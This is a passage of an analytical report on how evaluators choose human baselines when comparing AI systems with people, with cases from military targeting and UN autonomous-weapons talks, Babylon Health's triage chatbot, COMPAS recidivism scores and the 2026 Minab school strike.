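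An army can make the comparison more realistic in stages. After a laboratory test, it could repeat the comparison in a field exercise with interruptions, broken equipment and an opposing team that tries to deceive both sides. It could then run the software during real operations without showing its labels to anyone, and have investigators check a random sample of the cases where the software and the analysts disagreed. They should also check some cases where the two agreed, because both may be wrong. None of this recreates the fear of a crew under attack, so a laboratory result is better evidence about analysts far from the front than about soldiers in a firefight.

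### Testing people and AI as a team

Two groups of researchers have argued, in position papers at the machine-learning conference ICML, that evaluators should test people and AI together more often. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) call such tests "centaur evaluations" in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*. *A Case for Centaur Evaluations*, their version for the NeurIPS conference, adds that these tests can be more realistic and can directly measure qualities such as helpfulness. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*.

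Kulveit and colleagues make an economic argument that if developers compete to beat people working alone, they will build systems that replace workers instead of helping them. That matters less to an army trying to avoid killing civilians than their other point, that a team of people and software can perform worse when the software improves. They cite research in which this happened because people struggled to anticipate when a complex model would fail. Helmer and colleagues add that many military systems depend on a person to correct the machine's mistakes, but that testers generally don't check whether people do so.

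A full study would have at least three arms: analysts alone, software alone, and analysts with the software. The DoD manual requires a plan for evaluating the human-machine team, but its list of what a test strategy must include doesn't mention a comparison with people working without the AI. The manual excludes generative AI for now.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* proposes measuring how a team's performance changes with each additional minute of human time. In targeting, the results might look like this.

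| Review time per image (invented figures) | Team's mistakes per 1,000 images | Analyst hours per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0 |
| 20 seconds | 28 | 6 |
| 2 minutes | 22 | 33 |
| 10 minutes | 21 | 167 |

In this table, a 20-second check achieves little, a two-minute check prevents eight mistakes, and a ten-minute check prevents only one more. A commander could use such a table to decide how fast the unit can safely work, but couldn't decide this from the software's error rate alone.

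The main objection to comparing a human-AI team with the AI alone is that the team's advantage is often small, so detecting it takes more data. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used earlier results in which people scored 80.6%, AI 87.7% and the two together 89.3%. It calculated that 250 samples would be enough to detect the difference between people and AI, but that detecting the difference between the team and the AI alone would take 1,500.

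To save money, Kulveit and colleagues propose that developers first test the software alone, then with simulated users, and finally with real people when the system is close to deployment. They warn that simulated users probably underrepresent fatigue, emotion and bias, which are the weaknesses that matter most in a targeting cell. An army could use simulations to improve a display, but it should not approve a weapon based on them.

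Kulveit and colleagues want to keep tests of AI alone, which remain essential for autonomous weapons. A team test of such a weapon would have to measure the decisions of the people who choose where and when to use it.

### What a military could publish

Armies have good reasons to keep some test results secret. An enemy who learned that a system often misses trucks under a certain kind of netting would use that netting to hide its trucks. But governments disagree about how much openness they owe the public. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, describes some governments that think transparency includes disclosing information about testing and others that mean only that their own commanders should understand the systems. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, reports that basic information about whether the Pentagon's AI is effective and safe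 is often hidden even from Congress.

Much of what readers need to judge a comparison would be of little use to an enemy. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers who use a human baseline to state how they recruited participants, and asks those without one to explain why. An army could report the same information about its own comparisons.

| Could usually publish | Could show only to cleared inspectors |
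|---|---|
| Who the analysts were, how many took part and how the army chose them | Names and units |
| Time limits and general types of tools | Sensor resolution and software settings |
| Number of images and how the army established the correct answers | The images themselves |
| Mistakes of each kind by people, software and teams, with uncertainty | Results for particular terrain, camouflage or decoys |
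| The margin, the scoring rules and the date of the test | Methods of deception that worked |

For example, the published comparison between analysts and Maven omitted the sample size and time limit. Including them would have made its figures much easier to interpret without revealing how to fool the software.

Even overall error rates can be sensitive if they show that a new system is weak. An army could delay publication until it has replaced that version, or publish a range instead of an exact rate. Before the test, it should commit to publishing the results, because otherwise it could release only flattering ones. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the secret test plan in advance. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal the plan, but inspectors could later use it to confirm that nobody had changed the plan.

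This depends on having independent inspectors with enough time and access. The Pentagon's testing office lost many of its staff in 2025, and GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that those who remained had more work than they could handle. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) also raises the question of whether the office needs more secure workspace to oversee classified programmes. Because some systems are proprietary, the Brennan Center questions whether even the Pentagon can get the data it needs to monitor them. An army could avoid that problem by making access to test data a condition of the contract.

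Sharing results with other governments might also reduce suspicion. At the session that Helmer and colleagues describe, Adam Hepworth, an Australian Army officer, called sharing data on AI performance a crucial way to build confidence between countries. Rivals are unlikely to exchange details of their weapons' weaknesses, but they could agree on a common format for reporting how many people and images they tested and which human baseline they used.

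## How the choice of baseline has affected decisions to deploy

The best evidence that a comparison between an AI system and people influenced a decision to deploy is a document in which the decision-makers give it as a reason. A comparison can appear in a sales pitch or a diplomatic paper without influencing any decision. Timing is weaker evidence, because a government may adopt a system soon after a favourable comparison for reasons of cost or politics.

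### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 128-party treaty that restricts or bans particular types of weapon. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

The United States set out the case for the weapons in a series of papers, each with a somewhat different baseline. The first, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), compares weapons with autonomous guidance to unguided bombs and missiles, and predicts that future systems will cause less collateral damage than existing ones. *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) adds to the baseline commanders who don't know that civilians are nearby or who in good faith mistake them for fighters, and troops who have to return fire before they can take precautions.

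That paper gives no error rate for people, and much of its evidence concerns precision. One example is the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which survived hundreds of American sorties over seven years until a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. Better guidance reduced the number of bombs needed, but people chose the target both with and without it. The example is therefore little evidence that a machine would choose targets better, and a more accurate bomb can still be aimed at a misidentified target.

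A third paper, the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), uses the weakest human baseline of the series. It points out that systems such as Phalanx and Patriot hit incoming projectiles with far greater speed and accuracy than "a human gunner could achieve manually", but hardly anyone proposes using manually aimed guns against rockets. The paper also cites studies of the Patriot's attacks on friendly aircraft as evidence that operator error often causes failures. In the two 2003 attacks described earlier, the system misidentified the aircraft first. Counting such cases as human error worsens the human baseline and improves the machine's record.

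Only the United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) compares error rates directly. According to the paper, it seems reasonable for an operator to rely on software that labels something a military objective if the software has a very low rate of false positives, "even relative to" the rate for a person making the same assessment. The paper doesn't specify whether this person is an expert, a novice or a soldier under fire, though it later mentions "stressful and time-critical situations". Its example also involves combat and other intelligence that supports the label, so a lower rate than a person's is not enough by itself.

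The United States also changed its position on what follows from such a comparison. In 2017 it said that the benefits of "smart" weapons did not necessarily oblige states to use them. Two years later, it took a position close to Heller's argument, suggesting that the law might require using an autonomous system as a precaution if the system could secure an area with less risk to civilians than a minefield or artillery.

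Opponents have used a much more demanding standard or none at all. Human Rights Watch (2016) argued that a machine would have to replicate human judgment to tell fighters from civilians, and that it was "not credible to assume a solution will be found". That standard reflects what people can do at their best rather than how often they fail. By 2026 most of the demands were about control. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) calls on states to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, as well as systems whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. The first prohibition would cover even a weapon that never made a mistake, so no comparison with human error rates could make such a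 weapon permissible.

Critics still cite the risk of error. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reports that Human Rights Watch and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots warn of unpredictable behaviour and fatal errors. This is a reason for caution, but it includes no comparison with soldiers, who also make fatal errors.

CNA raised a different objection to the talks in its 2018 report, warning participants against putting rules above outcomes. It cited a study in which self-driving cars were five times as likely to crash as ordinary ones, even though they followed the rules of the road and were never at fault. Later figures for driverless cars are far better, but a weapon could still obey every rule its designers gave it and harm more civilians than soldiers would.

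The American argument was reflected in an agreed text in 2018, when the experts representing the treaty's parties adopted a guiding principle that "consideration should be given" to using these technologies to uphold the law. The principle includes neither a human baseline nor a claim that machines perform better. In a later statement, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), American diplomats said the principle "recognizes" that the technologies can be used in this way, which is stronger than agreeing to consider such use.

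In September 2026, the United States and Russia forced negotiators to remove several safeguards from a draft, including a requirement for humans to review targets that AI had selected, according to a Washington Post report cited in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). In November, seven states led by Austria, Brazil and others asked the treaty's review conference to begin negotiating binding rules. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported such an instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

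*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened during the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. Under the draft at about two in the morning, states would still "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. On 21 November the conference gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an instrument by consensus. States will decide later whether it will be binding.

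The documents show that the comparison mattered to the American position in 2018, because the United States gave the weapons' humanitarian benefits as its reason for urging states not to "stigmatize or ban" them. Its influence in 2026 can only be inferred, because by then the United States and Russia were arguing mainly that existing law was sufficient, while most governments replied that this law was not designed for automated targeting. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes both countries' resistance to new rules to wanting more freedom to develop the weapons. Without new rules, each state continues to decide for itself whether to deploy the weapons and which baseline, if any, they must beat.

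### Babylon Health's comparison with doctors

The British company Babylon Health offered video appointments with doctors and a chatbot that asked people about their symptoms, suggested possible causes and advised how urgently to seek care. Most of the chatbot's mistakes would not have been lethal, but someone having a heart attack could die if it told them to rest in bed.

In June 2018 Babylon announced that its AI had scored 81% on questions typical of the exam that British doctors take to become general practitioners. The average pass mark over the previous five years was 72%, and the company presented the score as evidence that its AI could match doctors.

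Like the US Army's vehicle-naming standard, a pass mark is only a minimum, so most doctors who passed may have scored higher than the AI. Babylon had also used sample questions and revision materials, because the Royal College of General Practitioners doesn't publish past papers. The college replied that an app might pass a test of knowledge but could not do what a GP does. Its exam also includes simulated consultations and an assessment of the trainee at work, and Babylon's AI took neither.

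Babylon also published a better comparison, in which the human baseline came from doctors who had attempted the same kind of task as the system. In *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors for the purpose of triage and diagnosis* (2018), Salman Razzaki and colleagues tested the system and seven doctors on 100 written cases. The system's triage advice was safe in 97.0% of cases, and the doctors' advice was safe in 93.1% on average.

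Hamish Fraser, Enrico Coiera and David Wong criticised this study in *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers* (*The Lancet*, November 2018). Doctors had entered the symptoms, but in real use patients would enter them, probably less clearly. The study did not test whether the differences were statistically significant. One of the seven doctors had also performed poorly, which skewed the results in the system's favour. Fraser and colleagues concluded that the study did not offer convincing evidence that the system could outperform doctors in any realistic situation, and that the system might do significantly worse.

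One doctor can noticeably shift the average in a group of seven. If, hypothetically, six doctors gave safe advice in 96% of cases and the seventh in 76%, the average would be 93.1%, the same as in the study. A system at 97% would beat that average by about four points but would beat six of the seven doctors by only one.

The comparison probably had little influence on the decision to use the product. GP at Hand, which let National Health Service patients register with a Babylon practice, opened in London in November 2017, seven months before the exam claim. The symptom checker then counted as a low-risk medical device, so Babylon could register it without proving it matched doctors. The service expanded to Birmingham in 2019, after the criticism in *The Lancet*. Favourable publicity may have helped it attract patients and investors, but no public document appears to give the exam score as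 a reason for the expansion.

The criticism doesn't seem to have ended the product either. Babylon went public in New York in 2021 at a valuation of about $4 billion and ran out of money in 2023. Its American business closed, and eMed bought much of the British one, including the operation behind GP at Hand. The failure was financial, so it isn't evidence about whether the chatbot was better or worse than a doctor.

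### COMPAS and predictions by lay people

Critics of COMPAS, the risk score at issue in *State v. Loomis*, chose untrained people as the baseline. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College, drew on the records of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predictions by 400 people recruited through a website for small paid tasks. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 defendants, covering age, sex, current charge and criminal history, and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. The study did not involve capital cases or predictions about whether someone would kill.

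| Who made the predictions | Correct predictions per 1,000 defendants |
|---|---|
| One participant, on average | 621 |
| COMPAS | 652 |
| The majority view of 20 participants | 670 |

COMPAS did better than the average participant but worse than a group of 20. The study became known for showing that lay people predict about as well as the software, but in court one judge, not a group of 20, decides at a hearing. Dressel and Farid also found that a simple formula using only age and number of previous convictions was right about 67% of the time. That may be the more useful comparison for a court deciding whether to pay for COMPAS, because the formula costs almost nothing.

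Equivant, which sells COMPAS, used the same numbers in its defence. It argued that the study added to the evidence that the tool predicts reasonably well, and that the risk score uses only six inputs, not the 137 that Dressel and Farid had mentioned. Both sides could therefore accept the measurement and disagree about what it meant. Matching amateurs is embarrassing for a company that markets its product as expert, but it doesn't show that the product is worse than a judge.

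*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), by Zhiyuan Lin, Jongbin Jung, Sharad Goel and Jennifer Skeem, repeated the experiment and then changed its conditions. Participants in the original study learned after every answer whether they had been right, whereas a judge setting bail or passing sentence may not find out for months, if ever. Under conditions like those of the original, people and algorithms again performed about equally. On three other datasets, the algorithms did better. The gap was especially large when participants received no feedback, and the algorithms also did better when both they and the participants had more detailed information about each defendant.

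In some of these tests, the algorithms approached 90% accuracy, compared with about 60% for people. If few of the defendants reoffended, much of that accuracy could come from predicting that hardly anyone would, as with the Oregon jurors. People who aren't told how rare reoffending is, and never learn whether their predictions were right, may predict it far too often. Feedback corrects this, which is one reason it can narrow the gap between people and algorithms.

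Neither study used judges, who have experience, see the defendant and hear from lawyers. Lin and colleagues made the test conditions more like a court's, but still used lay people as the baseline.

The two studies appear to have had little effect on courts. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had set its limits on COMPAS in 2016, before the studies, and no court seems to have adopted or abandoned the tool because of either one. Larger decisions about risk assessment were made for other reasons. In 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, an American group that had promoted such tools for bail decisions, withdrew its support over concerns about racial bias. Later that year, California voters rejected a law that would have replaced cash bail with risk assessments. Civil rights groups and the bail industry had both opposed it. Dane County acted before it had the full results of its own trial.

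### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that 123 children were killed. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults had died, according to Egypt Independent. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) notes that in September the US military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility. The military has not published its investigation, so most of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed officials.

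The accounts largely agree about the original mistake. The school building had once stood inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A wall was built between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to satellite analysis by Amnesty International that Air Force Times cites. Chennamkulath (2026) explains in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that the US military's records did not show the change. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike* reports a preliminary finding that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used coordinates based on old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

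People had several chances to catch the error. The school had a website. An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site years before the strike, but others missed the note and the military's computer systems did not share information, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that these warnings appeared in the Pentagon's software for developing targets.

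The part AI played is less clear. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons during the campaign. Their statements don't establish that Maven proposed the school as a target, and in March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether it had. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators were examining whether AI was to blame. It also reported that Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. The Decoder, by contrast, cites reports that Claude, built into Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

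Semafor's sources blamed people for the strike in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. In September, however, Outlook India reported that Pentagon investigators had found that outdated intelligence and AI-assisted targeting both contributed. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, relays a Bloomberg account of the unreleased review that also lists staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. The newsletter's headline goes further than the findings it describes, which include AI as one of several causes.

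These explanations rest on different baselines. Blaming people suggests that the strike would have happened without AI, because planners would have used the same outdated coordinates. Blaming reliance on AI compares the actual process with one in which enough analysts had hours to check each site. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) applies the legal standard, which is the same whether or not software proposed the target. It argues that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

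Outdated data makes it hard to attribute a mistake to either the software or the people using it. Suppose a force strikes 1,000 targets and 20 of the strikes are mistakes. Ten come from outdated records, four from software misreading current images and six from people misreading them.

| How an evaluator treats the outdated records (invented figures) | Human mistakes | Machine mistakes |
|---|---|---|
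| As human error, because people failed to update them | 16 | 4 |
| As machine error, because the software relied on them | 6 | 14 |
| As a separate category of 10 mistakes | 6 | 4 |

For the same campaign, people can appear four times as error-prone as the software or less than half as error-prone, depending on how errors are counted. Counting data errors separately is more useful, because a better algorithm and better-rested analysts could both fail in the same way if they relied on the same faulty record.

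Outdated records can also make the ground truth wrong. If evaluators had tested a system against the military's own database, which listed the school as a naval facility, they would have marked the correct label as an error. Human review does little to catch such mistakes when the reviewer sees the same database. Semafor notes that reviewers would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared old and new satellite images.

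It is uncertain whether the school would have been struck without AI. Planners might have struck it anyway if it was already on a list. But 1,000 targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, and a slower campaign might have left the school until later or given someone time to look it up. As with the strikes in Somalia, outsiders lack the records that would show which decisions depended on the software.

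Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 focused on the speed of such decisions, warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control as AI takes on a greater role (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their warning is more about the quality of human review than about whether people or machines make more mistakes. If they are right, a person's approval of a strike does not show that the person judged it competently, and an evaluator shouldn't use the result to measure what people can do.

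Central Command responded to the strike by tightening its procedures and using more AI to verify intelligence, The Yeshiva World reports. The implied baseline is the process that had just failed, with its missed note and unconnected systems. Software that compares old and new satellite images could well have spotted the wall, as could a person required to check a recent image before a strike on any site whose record is more than a year old. No public document appears to compare these two options, so it is unclear whether officials considered AI better than the alternatives or only better than the existing process.

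### Whether each side chooses a convenient baseline

The four cases only partly support the expectation that advocates of AI compare it with people at their worst and critics compare it with people at their best.

| Case | Advocates' or defenders' baseline | Critics' baseline | Decision | Evidence that the baseline mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN talks | Less precise weapons, gunners, people under stress | Sound human judgment, or human control whatever the error rate | Two more years of talks, no binding rules | Documented for the US position in 2018, inferred for 2026 |
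| Babylon | A pass mark, then seven doctors | A GP's whole job, or doctors in a realistic test | The service expanded, then the company failed financially | None found |
| COMPAS | Lay people without feedback | Lay people with feedback, alone and in groups | Courts kept using it within existing limits | None found |
| Minab | The process that failed | Well-staffed review, or all feasible precautions | Tighter procedures and more AI checks | Inferred |

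Babylon's pass mark, the American gunner and Human Rights Watch's 2016 argument fit the expected pattern best. The human baseline in the Human Rights Watch argument resembles the ideal soldier that Heller accuses critics of imagining.

The recidivism tool COMPAS is the clearest evidence that critics of a system do not always choose a strong human baseline. Dressel and Farid criticised the tool by comparing it with people who had no legal training, because a tie with amateurs is more damaging than a tie with judges. A weak baseline can therefore help a critic if the software fails to beat it. The test conditions, though, did favour each side's case. Dressel and Farid gave the lay people immediate feedback, which helped them. Lin and colleagues removed it, which helped the algorithms but was also more realistic, because courts rarely provide such feedback.

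Other critics didn't compare AI with ideal people either. Fraser and colleagues wanted a realistic test with actual patients, which Babylon might have passed. Human Rights Watch invoked a duty over Minab that requires only what is feasible. The advocates didn't always choose the easiest comparison, since the 2019 American paper called for supporting intelligence as well as a low false-positive rate.

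The baseline has had a more visible effect on driving, where regulators made the competent and careful driver the standard in rules that vehicles must meet. No comparable rule binds buyers of targeting software. Armies may still compare such software with a human baseline in secret when they decide what to buy, so the baseline could determine a purchase without the public knowing.
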